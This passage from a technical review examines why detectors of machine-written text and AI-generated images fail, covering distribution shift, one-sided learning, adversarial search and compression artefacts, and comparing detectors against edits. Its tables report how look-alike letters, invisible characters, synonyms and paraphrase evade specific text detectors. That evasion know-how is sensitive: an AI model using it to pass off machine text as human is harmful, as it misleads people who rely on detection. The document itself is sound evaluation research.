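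The 2019 paper's second explanation is one-sided learning, in which the discriminator learns features of its generator's output and classifies any text without them as human-written. An edit then works by removing one of those features, whether or not it makes the text improbable. Unedited output from another generator could also pass as human if it lacks them. Making a human passage look machine-written should be harder, because the edit has to add such a feature.

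Selection by search works mostly by giving an attacker many tries. Suppose a random edit fools a discriminator 2 per cent of the time. If edits succeed or fail independently, someone who tries 100 edits of the same passage and keeps the highest-scored one will succeed with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87 per cent. A discriminator can therefore look reliable on random edits and still fail against almost any attacker who tries enough of them.

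Several of these explanations can be true together. A search can only find high scores that already exist, so selection by search always depends on one of the other explanations, or on ordinary mistakes, to produce them. One-sided learning may be how a network fills in scores that the training data didn't determine. If so, it would explain the direction of the errors, which distribution shift alone does not. Distribution shift and target mismatch can't both explain the score of a single passage, because the data either determined that score or didn't. But both can apply to one set of edits if some edits produce text like C and others produce text like D.

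### How much error a shift allows

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a limit on how often a classifier can be wrong on inputs from a new distribution. Leaving out a term for finite samples, it is

**error on new inputs ≤ error on the training distribution + ½d + λ.**

Here λ is the smallest total of the two errors that any single classifier of the permitted type can achieve. The divergence d measures how much the two distributions differ, based on how often classifiers of that type disagree with each other. Any two such classifiers have a disagreement rate on each distribution, and d is twice the largest gap between those two rates over all pairs of classifiers.

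To prove the bound, let h be the trained classifier and h* the classifier that achieves λ. On new inputs, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on new inputs is at most ½d higher than on the training distribution, where they can disagree only if one of them is wrong. Adding these rates gives the bound.

Suppose the training passages and the edited ones barely overlap. With a flexible neural network, some pair of classifiers will agree on almost every training passage and disagree on almost every edited one, so ½d will be close to 1, its maximum. If the training error is 0.05, ½d is 0.98 and λ is 0.02, the upper bound on the error for edited passages is 0.05 + 0.98 + 0.02 = 1.05, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

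The omitted term loosens the bound further. It covers the uncertainty from estimating d with samples, and it grows with the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a set of classifiers is. With a VC dimension of one million and a million samples from each distribution, this term alone is about 21.

A small λ means that one classifier could handle both kinds of passage, so retraining might work. Distribution shift makes it possible for the original discriminator to fail, but the bound gives no reason to expect that it will, or that it will mistake machine text for human text rather than the reverse.

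An earlier bound in the same paper has a separate term for the difference in labels between the two distributions, which Ben-David and colleagues expect to be small. With target mismatch, the labels differ a lot on the edited passages, because the training question and the user's question have different answers there.

### Models that differ only outside the training data

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training method underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data. These models may behave very differently on other inputs, and the usual evaluation would not show which one the method had produced.

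They contrast underspecification with structural failure, where the training data contain a signal that is useful there but misleading elsewhere. One skin-cancer classifier, for example, relied on ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. Every model trained well on those images should learn to use the ink. If the problem is underspecification, models that differ only in their random seed (the number that fixes the starting weights and other chance choices in training) can fail in different ways.

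In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), six training runs of a speech recogniser with different seeds produced word error rates that differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from the training collection, but by up to 8.57 points on another collection.

This suggests training several discriminators with different seeds and scoring the same edited passages with each. If the scores vary widely, the training data probably didn't determine how edited passages should be scored, as the distribution-shift explanation holds. If every discriminator labels the passages human, target mismatch or one-sided learning becomes more likely. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because the discriminators share an architecture and often the same pretrained weights, which could produce the same scores even where the training data doesn't determine them.

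Seeds also matter when comparing a discriminator before and after a change in its training. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) simulates how variation between seeds raises the evidence needed to claim that one model outperforms another. If a single retrained discriminator is fooled by slightly fewer edits than the old one, the difference might be due only to its seed.

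### Adversarial examples in natural-looking inputs

Much of the theory of adversarial inputs comes from work on image classifiers. A common explanation is that these inputs lie off the data manifold, the relatively small set of images that the data-generating process could produce. This explanation is close to distribution shift.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested whether adversarial images leave the data manifold. Some of their tests used letters that a program had drawn in 1,000 fonts with random rotations and distortions, so they knew exactly which images could occur. When they attacked a classifier by changing pixels, the resulting images did leave the manifold, and the closest image the program could have drawn was almost always the original.

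Stutz and colleagues then attacked by changing the program's settings instead of the pixels, so every result was an image the program could produce. They still found errors, though with much more difficulty. More training images made these attacks succeed less often but hardly changed the success rate of ordinary pixel attacks. They concluded that errors on the manifold are ordinary mistakes that either a search or a test set can find.

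Unusual inputs fool a classifier much more easily, but ordinary ones can fool it too. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) found that, on a controlled image task, confining attacks to the data manifold removed 90 per cent of the adversarial errors. The remaining errors tended to lie near the true class boundary, where the right answer is harder to see.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined how much of the space of possible images a network assigns to each class. They adjusted random noise until the network gave a chosen class a probability above 0.9. By one measure, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while natural images of a class varied in about 10. Almost any image is therefore close to one the network would confidently assign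 to any given class. If text discriminators are similar, undetermined scores could be far from zero in either direction, and changing a few words of a passage could be enough to produce either kind of score.

Researchers also dispute whether adversarial examples exploit mistakes at all. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many exploit "non-robust features", patterns that do predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. They slightly altered small photographs from ten classes so that a classifier put each one in a randomly chosen class, and then used that class as the label. A picture that a person would recognise as a dog might now be labelled "truck". A new classifier trained only on these pictures was right on 63.3 per cent of normal test images, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. When the new labels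 instead followed a fixed rule, so that the visible content of each class always went with the same wrong label, a classifier trained on them was still right on 43.7 per cent. The alterations must therefore have contained real information about the classes.

Ilyas and colleagues accept that other causes may exist, and Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, separate two kinds of attack. When they repeated the experiment, accuracy was 62.0 and 33.4 per cent. But when they used attacks built to fool one classifier without fooling others trained from different seeds, accuracy was only 11.3 and 7.8 per cent, about as good as guessing. They call these attacks "adversarial bugs", which exploit weak spots of one particular trained model. The share of successful attacks that barely changed the other models' outputs fell from 64.3 per cent with the smallest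 alterations to 0.2 per cent with alterations eight times as large.

Both kinds have a counterpart in text. If a generator overuses a phrase, its discriminator can learn a real but fragile feature, since the phrase is good evidence until someone deletes it. An edit that exploits this should fool discriminators trained from several seeds, and it needn't make the passage improbable. An edit that fools only one of them probably works because the training data didn't determine how the edited passage should be scored.

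Other recent work links adversarial examples to superposition, the apparent tendency of networks to store more features than they have dimensions, which makes the features overlap and interfere. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) presents experiments in which this interference is at least one cause of adversarial examples. According to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), an attacker can activate features in combinations that natural data never produce. That would be a distribution shift in which only the combination of features is new. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to connect superposition to non-robust features, but still describes the origin of adversarial examples as an open question.

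### Five tests

The simplest test compares random edits with edits chosen to fool the discriminator, at equal perplexity. If improbability alone fools the discriminator, both should succeed equally often. If the chosen edits do much better, their success depends partly on something perplexity doesn't measure. The success rate of random edits also indicates how many errors there are for a search to find. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that even image classifiers trained on noisy images misclassified many noisy versions of most test images.

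Another test restricts the search to edits that keep the passage probable under the generator, as Stutz and colleagues did with their drawing program. If the negatives were top-k samples, every word in the edited passage, including those after the replacement, should stay among the k most likely. Such edits should rarely fool the discriminator if the 2019 explanation is right, but they could often fool it if the cause is one-sided learning or fragile features.

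The results of retraining on edits are easy to misread. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) further trained existing language models on a small number of examples from a difficult test set. If a model then does well on both the original and the difficult test, the original training data probably lacked variety. If neither result changes, the weakness probably lies in the model. For one model that judged whether a sentence followed from another, 100 examples closed more than 90 per cent of the gap caused by adding "and false is not true", but misspellings remained difficult after retraining.

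Target mismatch and one-sided learning also predict that a discriminator will recover when it is retrained with edits among the negatives, so recovery doesn't confirm distribution shift. Adding those edits changes both what the score measures and which marks the discriminator learns. To test for selection by search, the attacker has to search again against the retrained discriminator.

Liu and colleagues warn that their method is not very informative when nearly all the new examples have the same label. If every edited passage is a negative, the discriminator can learn to classify any passage with odd words as machine-written. The training set should therefore also contain human passages with the same kinds of edit, still labelled human.

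Training a discriminator on some kinds of edit and testing it on another shows how general the recovery is. It could train on replaced words, for example, and be tested on deleted words or reordered sentences. Liu and colleagues describe a narrow fix in reading comprehension, where the misleading sentence always came at the end of the paragraph, so models could learn to ignore the last sentence. Success on the omitted kind of edit would suggest that the discriminator had learned something broader. Failure is harder to interpret, because those edits are unfamiliar, absent from the negatives and also free of the learned marks. Training with different seeds may help, since one-sided learning predicts a verdict of "human" from every seed, whereas an undetermined score need not give a consistent verdict.

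The last test trains one discriminator on human text and unedited output and tests it on edited output, then trains a second with the edited and unedited output swapped. If edits fool discriminators by making text strange, the second discriminator should do well, because unedited output is fluent and ordinary. If it classifies unedited output as human, text doesn't have to be strange to fool a discriminator, and what matters is that the output was missing from the negatives. That result would fit one-sided learning or target mismatch. If the second discriminator does well and the first fails, the distance between the two distributions can't be the whole explanation, because d and λ are the same in both directions.

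### A worked design with 1,000 passages

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an experimenter has 1,000 machine-written passages with a perplexity of about 20, all of which the discriminator correctly labels "machine". For each passage, the experimenter searches for the five replacements that raise the score most while bringing the perplexity to between 95 and 105. The experimenter then puts random words in the same five positions, redrawing them until the perplexity falls in the same range. The positions have to match because the 2019 discriminator was sensitive only to edits near the ends of a passage.

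Repeat both procedures with the perplexity held between 19 and 21. This gives four edited versions of every passage. The table shows four possible results, as the percentage of passages that the discriminator now labels "human":

| Result | Random, probable | Chosen, probable | Random, improbable | Chosen, improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 8 | 75 | 84 |
| Q | 2 | 8 | 5 | 80 |
| R | 2 | 76 | 5 | 80 |
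| S | 55 | 70 | 58 | 73 |

With 1,000 passages, the margin of error on each rate is at most about three points, so the large differences aren't due to chance.

In result P, improbability accounts for nearly all of the effect, and the search adds little. This could be target mismatch, or the network could happen to give strange text high scores. As with sentences C and D, perplexity under the generator can't distinguish these explanations. Separating edits that are unusual but natural from those that are plain nonsense would help, as would comparing seeds. High scores only for the natural wording would favor target mismatch.

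Result Q requires both improbable text and a search, as we would expect if training leaves scores on unfamiliar text undetermined and the search selects edits that shift the score the desired way. Random edits succeed at similar rates on probable and improbable text, 2 and 5 per cent, but the search succeeds on 8 per cent of probable passages and 80 per cent of improbable ones. This could happen if the errors on probable text come from a few borderline passages, while those on improbable text are spread across most of the 1,000. The earlier figure of 87 per cent assumed that errors were spread evenly. Another check is to search for edits that make human passages look machine-written. If those succeed about as often, one-sided learning is a poor explanation.

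Result R counts against the 2019 explanation. The search does almost as well when the text stays probable under the generator, so the discriminator must have weaknesses within the generator's usual range. A likely reason is that the discriminator relies on fragile features, and training on improbable edits might not change that.

In result S, almost any edit fools the discriminator, even random swaps that leave the passage probable. This suggests that its learning was one-sided, relying only on marks of generated text, and that those marks are easy to break. If so, the same random swaps should barely change how it classifies human passages, which have no such marks to remove.

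Suppose we get result Q and retrain the discriminator on chosen edits of other passages, both human and machine-written. Suppose also that the old edits of the 1,000 passages then succeed 4 per cent of the time, down from 80. If a new search against the retrained discriminator succeeds on 12 per cent of the passages, the training has removed most of the weakness, at least for this kind of edit. If it succeeds on 70 per cent, the discriminator has learned to recognise the old edits and the search has found new ones.

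## Image detectors that call everything unfamiliar real

If a detector's learning is one-sided, it should label even unedited fakes from an unfamiliar generator as real. Images are a good test of this because image generators have changed design several times, and each new design produces kinds of fakes that were absent from older detectors' training data.

### Trained on ProGAN, tested on diffusion models

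*Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (Ojha, Li and Lee, 2023) tested a detector that other researchers had released in 2020. The detector is a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image-recognition network, trained to distinguish 360,000 photographs in the LSUN collection from 360,000 images made by ProGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN). Training included random blurring and JPEG compression, which helped it detect images from other GANs.

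It did much worse on diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, and on an open imitation of OpenAI's DALL-E. Half of each test set was real. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Source of the fakes | Real images | Fake images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 98.64 | 62.91 | 80.77 |
| GauGAN | 99.40 | 59.10 | 79.25 |
| Latent diffusion | 99.61 | 3.05 | 51.33 |
| Guided diffusion | 99.14 | 4.67 | 51.90 |
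| DALL-E imitation | 99.61 | 4.90 | 52.26 |

The detector was nearly always right on real images and nearly always wrong on diffusion fakes, so its average near 50 per cent did not come from random guessing. The real images in the latent-diffusion test were unfamiliar too, since they came from LAION, a collection of web images. Over all 19 test sets, the detector was right on 99.50 per cent of real images and 30.20 per cent of fakes. If training had simply left the scores of unfamiliar images undetermined, as with sentence D, we might expect errors in both directions.

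A badly placed threshold is only part of the problem. When Ojha and colleagues used the correct labels to pick the best threshold for each test set, accuracy on the latent-diffusion test rose only to 63.15 per cent.

They also trained the same kind of network on latent-diffusion fakes and tested it on GANs. Here they reported average precision (AP), which measures ranking. To compute it, sort the images from most to least fake, note at each fake the share of fakes so far, and average those shares. A random order gives an AP about equal to the share of fakes in the test set, which was 50 per cent here. The network's AP on GAN images was only 60.17 per cent. The failure therefore occurs in both directions between GANs and diffusion models, which is hard to explain by saying that one kind of fake is stranger than the other. (AP doesn't show whether the errors ran towards "real" in this case.)

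### The marks of a GAN

Ojha and colleagues call the real class a "sink" because it holds everything the detector doesn't recognise as the kind of fake it was trained on. They plotted the features in the detector's second-to-last layer for four groups of images: GAN fakes, the photographs used to train the GAN, diffusion fakes and the photographs used to train the diffusion model. The GAN fakes formed a tight cluster, and the other three groups merged into a looser one.

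This plot adds less evidence than it seems to. The last layer uses these same features to separate real from fake, so images it classifies the same way will tend to lie together. The plotting method, t-SNE, also does not reliably show how tight a cluster is.

The frequency evidence is more informative. Ojha and colleagues subtracted a blurred copy from each image to leave only the fine detail, then averaged this detail over 2,000 images and took its Fourier transform, which makes regularly repeating patterns visible. Images from two GANs, CycleGAN and StarGAN, had a distinct repeating pattern. Diffusion images, like photographs, lacked it.

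A second detector probably relied on such a pattern. It looked only at the Fourier transforms of images, and the fakes it was trained on came from CycleGAN. It caught 100 per cent of the fakes from CycleGAN and from StarGAN, whose patterns are very similar. In the other 17 test sets it never caught more than 3.9 per cent of the fakes, although it was right on at least 99 per cent of the real images in nearly every set. One-sided learning predicts this result, and in this case the pattern is visible.

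### Features learned for another task

If training on real and fake images makes a network keep only the features that expose the fakes it was trained on, one remedy is to use features learned for another task. Ojha and colleagues used CLIP, a network trained to match 400 million images with their captions, and kept its weights fixed. CLIP's last layer turns an image into 768 numbers. One version of their detector finds the training image with the most similar numbers and copies its label, or takes a vote among several such images. Another trains a single linear layer on the numbers.

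With the same ProGAN training images, accuracy on the unfamiliar diffusion and DALL-E images rose from 53–58 per cent to 82–84 per cent for the nearest-neighbour version and about 82 per cent for the linear one. Average precision rose from 75.51 per cent to 90.58 and 95.00 per cent respectively.

CLIP helped only when its weights were frozen. When Ojha and colleagues trained the whole CLIP network to detect fakes, it caught 3.91 per cent of latent-diffusion images, about as few as the ResNet-50 had. Training on fakes from two generators didn't solve the problem either. A network trained on both ProGAN and latent-diffusion fakes did well on those two but remained poor on others.

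The frozen features reduced the bias towards "real" but did not remove it. In the latent-diffusion test, the nearest-neighbour version with nine votes correctly classified 92 per cent of real images and 90 per cent of fakes. In the guided-diffusion test, it correctly classified 93 per cent of real images but only 49 per cent of fakes.

### WEBP compression in the real images

Rajan and Lee (2025), in *Stay-Positive*, found that some detectors do learn features of real images, but accidental ones. Lee is an author of both papers. They studied two ResNet-50 detectors from earlier work. Both were trained on real images from LSUN and COCO (another photo collection) and on images generated by a latent diffusion model.

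LSUN's photographs were compressed with WEBP, a web format that discards some detail, and then saved as PNG files, which lose nothing further. The files give no sign of the earlier compression, but its marks remain in the images. The fakes had no such marks, so a detector could use the marks as evidence that an image was real.

To test this, Rajan and Lee trained one detector on real images that included LSUN photographs and another on real images from COCO only. They made the fakes by passing real photographs through the diffusion model's autoencoder, which reduces an image to a compact code and rebuilds it. They then tested both detectors on 500 uncompressed photographs and 500 images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a latent diffusion model, compressing only the fakes. The average precision of the detector trained with LSUN fell as the compression got stronger, but leaving LSUN out largely prevented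 the fall.

Resizing caused a similar problem. One detector's training pipeline cropped images and shrank them to 256 by 256 pixels. Real photographs were usually larger than that originally, so the detector learned to treat signs of shrinking as evidence that an image was real, and it had trouble with shrunken fakes.

The data behind the sink-class result contain the same accident. Rajan and Lee trained a new ResNet-50 on the 360,000 LSUN photographs and 360,000 ProGAN images, and it became much worse at detecting another GAN's fakes once they were compressed with WEBP. A detector trained on these data can therefore learn to treat WEBP marks as a feature of real photographs, so the real class need not be merely a sink. But the accident probably doesn't explain why the detector that Ojha and colleagues tested missed 97 per cent of latent-diffusion fakes. That detector had a different training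 recipe, and images straight from a diffusion model shouldn't contain WEBP marks.

### Removing the evidence for "real"

The last layer of these networks adds up weighted features. An earlier step sets negative feature values to zero, so every feature hᵢ is zero or positive, and the sign of its weight wᵢ determines which verdict it supports. Rajan and Lee give fakes the label 1, so their sum has the opposite sign to a score where higher means "more real":

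probability of "fake" = σ(fake part + real part + b).

The fake part is the sum of wᵢhᵢ over the positive weights, the real part is the same sum over the negative weights, and b is a constant.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that traces of a diffusion model contribute 4, marks of WEBP compression contribute −6, and b is 0. An uncompressed fake then totals 4, which gives a 98 per cent probability of "fake". Compression lowers the total to −2 and the probability to 12 per cent, even though the diffusion traces still contribute 4.

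Rajan and Lee propose removing the part of the score that counts towards "real". They freeze every layer except the last, reset that layer's weights to zero and retrain it, setting any weight that turns negative back to zero after each step. In the example, WEBP marks would then have no effect on the score, which would stay at 98 per cent for the compressed fake.

Rajan and Lee expected this to help with newer generators as well. FLUX reproduces fine details, such as lettering, that older latent diffusion models blur. A detector trained on the older fakes may have learned that sharp detail means a photograph. Rajan and Lee passed 3,000 photographs through both kinds of autoencoder. The FLUX versions had a much weaker fake part and often a stronger real part.

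The table shows average precision (AP), in per cent, before and after retraining. The first detector used images generated from text prompts as negatives, and the second used photographs rebuilt by the autoencoder. aMUSEd is another recent generator, and the last row is for photographs in which a diffusion model repainted about half the pixels.

| Fakes | First detector, before | After | Second detector, before | After |
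|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 57.25 | 99.33 | 80.64 | 90.50 |
| aMUSEd | 89.18 | 99.80 | 87.20 | 98.11 |
| Half-repainted photographs | 6.13 | 97.48 | 49.69 | 99.66 |

A random ranking would give an AP of about 33 per cent in the first two rows and just under 5 per cent in the last, which had 300 fakes and 6,000 real images. The first detector was therefore close to guessing on repainted photographs.

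The FLUX result is hard to reconcile with purely one-sided learning. The frozen features already contained enough evidence to detect FLUX images almost perfectly, but the features that count toward "real" had apparently outweighed it. Refitting the positive weights could still explain some of the gain, because Rajan and Lee report no comparison with a last layer retrained without the constraint.

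Retraining didn't help everywhere. On two test sets, accuracy fell from 99.96 and 99.87 per cent to 86.75 per cent on both. The real images in these sets were frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto, which contain some patterns that the detector uses to identify fakes. Enlarging a real photograph still made the retrained detector more likely to classify it as fake. On generators that the original detectors already handled well, average precision changed little and sometimes fell.

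Retraining also improved resistance to WEBP compression, but the detector trained without LSUN remained more resistant. Rajan and Lee suggest that a feature deeper in the network may respond to diffusion traces only when WEBP marks are absent. The constraint allows such a feature because its weight is positive. If compression cut that feature's contribution from 4 to 1 in the example, the probability of "fake" would fall from 98 to 73 per cent.

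Ojha and colleagues blame detectors for looking only for marks of fakes, while Rajan and Lee get better results by forcing them to do so, because the two papers set different tasks. Ojha and colleagues wanted to detect fakes from any generator, including designs absent from the detector's training data. Rajan and Lee wanted to detect fakes from one family of generators, and they accept that an image without that family's marks may come from another generator. Their detector does well at the task it was trained for, but a user who takes its "real" label to mean that a camera took the image makes the error of target mismatch.

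### Processed images in 2026

Photographs and fakes that circulate online have usually been through compression, resizing or both. Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *REALIS*, measured the effect with 1.43 million images, real ones and fakes from 42 recent generators. They applied 35 kinds of processing at five strengths, usually several in a row, to real and fake images alike. They compared detectors as originally released, detectors given further training on their data, and general vision-language models simply asked to judge the images. The table gives the average AUROC on the hardest test set, where 0.5 amounts to guessing:

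| Detectors | Clean images | Processed images |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Further trained on REALIS | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Vision-language models | 0.73 | 0.59 |

The detector that Ojha and colleagues built on frozen CLIP features now performs poorly in its original form, with an AUROC of 0.44 on the clean images and 0.42 on the processed ones. After further training, it reached 0.82 on clean images and 0.75 on processed ones, the best result on processed images. Another detector scored higher on clean images but fell to about 0.63 after processing.

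Once training covered 19 generators, the further-trained detectors did about as well on unfamiliar generators as on familiar ones. On clean images, their average AUROC was 0.864 for familiar generators and 0.870 for unfamiliar ones in the validation set, and 0.865 and 0.853 in the ordinary test set. Varied negatives therefore seem to help much more than the two-generator experiment suggested. The detectors still did worse on the newest generators, at about 0.75, but Gushchin and colleagues deliberately chose difficult images for that set.

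Gushchin and colleagues based part of that choice on the log density ratio, which they estimated from descriptions of each image's content, structure and quality. They kept images with a value between −0.5 and 0.5, where neither class is more than about 1.65 times as common as the other. This lowered the average AUROC of existing detectors only from 0.826 to 0.809. Restricting the fakes to the hardest generators lowered it further, to 0.723.

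Researchers disagree about which cues detectors learn. In *Beyond Semantic Features*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that detectors overfit to patterns in the content of their training images more than to fine-grained traces. They disrupted content by replacing each of the 256 possible pixel values with another, which improved accuracy on unfamiliar GANs by 20.3 points over the frozen-CLIP detector. Matching content in REALIS had only a small effect, which suggests that subject matter isn't the main cue for most existing detectors. But Zhou and colleagues also count blur and odd textures as content, and the matching may not have removed those. Under either explanation, detectors learn cues specific to particular generators.

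Processing shifted different detectors in different directions. At a fixed threshold, detectors built for the task generally missed more fakes and also called more real photographs fake. JPEG and repeated compression especially increased the number of missed fakes. Neural codecs, which compress an image and rebuild it with a neural network, mostly increased the number of real photographs called fake. Detectors used as released also missed fewer fakes after neural compression, so their verdicts shifted towards "fake" overall. The vision-language model that Gushchin and colleagues examined shifted towards "fake" with every group of transformations.

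The ProGAN and CycleGAN detectors strongly support Bakhtin and colleagues' surmise about one-sided learning in text, since they almost always passed unfamiliar images as real. But the LSUN detectors learned an accidental mark of real images, and processing can make real photographs look fake to several kinds of detector, so the claim doesn't hold for every detector. This is probably because training favors whichever marks most easily separate real images from fakes. In early GAN images those marks were in the fakes, so learning was one-sided. If only the photographs were compressed, the easiest mark to learn can be in the photographs.

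### Improbable images and lost cues

A compressed fake could count as a low-probability edit. A generator is very unlikely to produce the exact pattern that WEBP compression leaves, so compression should make the image much less probable under the generator. But none of these papers measured that probability, and there is no simple way to calculate it for a GAN.

The WEBP experiment is still informative, because both detectors scored the same compressed fakes and neither had seen WEBP marks in a negative. Compression badly misled only the detector that had seen those marks among its positives. So the lack of similar negatives wasn't enough to cause the failure. (The detector without LSUN also had a different mix of training scenes, which might account for some of the difference.)

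For the detector trained with LSUN, WEBP marks resemble sentence C, since they are common in the positives and absent from the negatives. Treating them as evidence of a real image is correct for the task the detector was trained on. An image with both WEBP marks and traces of a diffusion model is more like sentence D, because neither training set contained that combination. Training therefore didn't determine how the detector should weigh the two kinds of evidence against each other.

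JPEG compression probably works differently in the REALIS results, where the extra missed fakes suggest that it erased the traces that detectors relied on. Other evidence may have survived. Rafi, Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images*, degraded real and fake images in the same way and trained new classifiers on the results. With faces shrunk from 256 by 256 pixels to 16 by 16, the best classifiers were right on 73.7 to 91.9 per cent of images, depending on the generator. Accuracy fell to between 58.1 and 69.3 per cent at 4 by 4 pixels, where a person can no longer see a face.

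Classifiers trained on images from another collection after severe JPEG compression reached accuracies between 75.9 and 92.6 per cent. Those figures are less reliable, because earlier work found that the real and fake images in that collection already differed in compression.

Compression is therefore better described as changing the detector's cues than as a low-probability edit. WEBP adds a cue for "real" if the training photographs included WEBP compression, JPEG can remove cues for "fake", and neural codecs seem to add cues for "fake". All three should make a fake less probable under its generator, so improbability can't explain why they cause different errors.

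If the evidence survives processing, training on processed images should recover some of the lost accuracy. Rafi and colleagues' classifiers had an easy version of this task, with one known generator and one known kind of damage. In REALIS, the further training covered JPEG compression, blur, noise, cropping and color changes, but not neural codecs, repeated compression or watermarks. The further-trained detectors did better on processed images than the detectors used as released, but their average AUROC was still only 0.65.

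## Text detectors since 2019: edited documents and negatives made by attack

In *Learning Globally Optimized Language Structure via Adversarial Training*, Yin (2023) followed Bakhtin and colleagues' recommendation to include attacked text among the negatives and tested the idea on arithmetic.

### Negatives from the discriminator's own high scores

Yin starts from maximum-likelihood training, which treats the score as a probability model in its own right. Each possible sequence x has the probability

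p(x) = e^(s(x)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of e^(s(x)) over all sequences. Training tries to make the real data as probable as possible, so it raises the average of log p(x) = s(x) − log Z over the real data. The negatives come from the log Z term. When a parameter of the network changes, log Z changes at the average rate at which the score changes over sequences drawn from p. Each training step therefore raises the scores of real sequences and lowers the scores of sequences that are likely under the discriminator's own model.

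Suppose only three sequences exist. Two are ordinary and score 1, and the third is nonsense but scores 5. Since e⁵ is about 148 and e¹ is about 2.7, the nonsense has 96 per cent of the probability and would make up about that share of the negatives until its score fell. A generator that almost never writes the nonsense would probably supply no copies of it.

The ideal score also changes to log p_data(x) plus a constant, and no longer includes the generator's probability. Sentence C from the earlier example would then get a low score, because people rarely write it.

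Sampling from p is hard for text because common methods move an input in small steps along the gradient, and one word can't change gradually into another. Yin uses an attack on the discriminator instead. The attack starts with a sequence from the generator and uses the gradient to find the token with the most influence on the score. It then tries a set of permitted substitutes for that token and keeps the one with the highest score. After five rounds, the result becomes a negative, and training lowers its score. The next attack runs against the updated discriminator, so it can exploit only the errors that remain. Yin doesn't prove that these attacks find high-scoring sequences in the same proportions as sampling from p would.

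The test task was addition, and each sequence was a complete sum with two ten-digit numbers and an eleven-digit total. The generator was a one-layer LSTM trained on only 1,000 sums. The discriminator was a two-layer transformer that first learned to predict the digits of 100,000 sums, then trained on 1,000 correct sums and 1,000 from the generator.

Yin then took new sums from the generator, altered them with the same kind of attack, and counted how many digits of the total were right. With the attack-trained discriminator, the totals became much more accurate as the attack took more steps. Yin also repeated the experiment without attack training, using a discriminator trained on the generator's unaltered sums. Attacking this discriminator improved the totals only slightly, so a higher score often didn't mean a better sum, just as the 2019 edit raised a passage's score while ruining the passage.

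This test does search again after retraining, but with the same attack used in training. It measures how correct the altered sums were, not how often a wrong sum still outscored a right one. The comparison with Deng and colleagues' method is also uneven, because that discriminator made 5 passes through the data and the attack-trained one made as many as 55.

An addition problem has one right answer and uses very few symbols, so it is far easier than prose. Even so, results varied enough between training runs that Yin did ten. The method also takes a lot of computation. If every token had 50 permitted substitutes, making one negative would require five gradient calculations and 250 further scores.

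### Misspellings, odd characters and synonyms

Detectors of machine-written text have to handle edits made by people, writing assistants and tools sold to evade detection. Some detectors are trained classifiers, which are discriminators in the sense used so far. Others, such as Binoculars, need no training examples and use language models to measure how predictable a text is.

Papers on detection usually treat "machine" as the positive class, so the false-positive rate is the share of human texts labelled "machine". Detectors can be compared fairly only when this rate is fixed first. *Who Writes What* (2025) uses a threshold of 0.5 for every detector and reports false-positive rates from zero for Binoculars to 99.3 per cent for GLTR, an older method.

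*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 detectors on more than six million texts from 11 generators, with 11 kinds of alteration. The table shows the percentage of machine-written texts that each of five detectors caught at a 5 per cent false-positive rate. The first is a RoBERTa network (a pretrained language model) trained on GPT-2's output. RADAR is a classifier trained against a paraphrasing model, and the last two are commercial products.

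| Detector | Unedited | Misspellings | Look-alike letters | Synonyms | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (GPT-2) | 56.7 | 39.5 | 21.3 | 79.4 | 72.9 |
| RADAR | 70.9 | 69.5 | 59.3 | 67.5 | 67.3 |
| Binoculars | 79.6 | 78.0 | 37.7 | 43.5 | 80.3 |
| GPTZero | 66.5 | 65.1 | 66.2 | 61.0 | 64.0 |
| Originality | 85.0 | 78.6 | 9.3 | 96.5 | 96.7 |

Replacing words with synonyms should make a text less probable under its generator, yet it made two of the trained detectors better at catching the text. The replacement words came from BERT, a language model about as old as GPT-2 and trained on similar data, and Dugan and colleagues suggest that the edits may therefore have made the text more like the detectors' own training examples. An edit can apparently move a text away from its generator and towards the negatives at the same time.

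These figures don't show what the same edits do to human text. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, edited both human and machine texts in a sample of 2,160 RAID documents and ran nine detectors on them. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1 per cent of unedited human documents. Each cell below gives the percentage of machine texts flagged, then the percentage of human texts flagged.

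| Detector | Unedited | Misspellings | Look-alike letters | Invisible characters | Synonyms | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 74 / 1 | 72 / 0 | 16 / 0 | 80 / 62 | 30 / 0 | 68 / 14 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 69 / 1 | 65 / 0 | 8 / 1 | 6 / 2 | 22 / 0 | 59 / 20 |
| Log-likelihood | 21 / 1 | 19 / 1 | 11 / 0 | 95 / 98 | 9 / 0 | 6 / 0 |
| RADAR | 24 / 1 | 22 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 16 / 1 | 21 / 3 |
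| RoBERTa (ChatGPT) | 23 / 1 | 21 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 17 / 1 | 19 / 7 |

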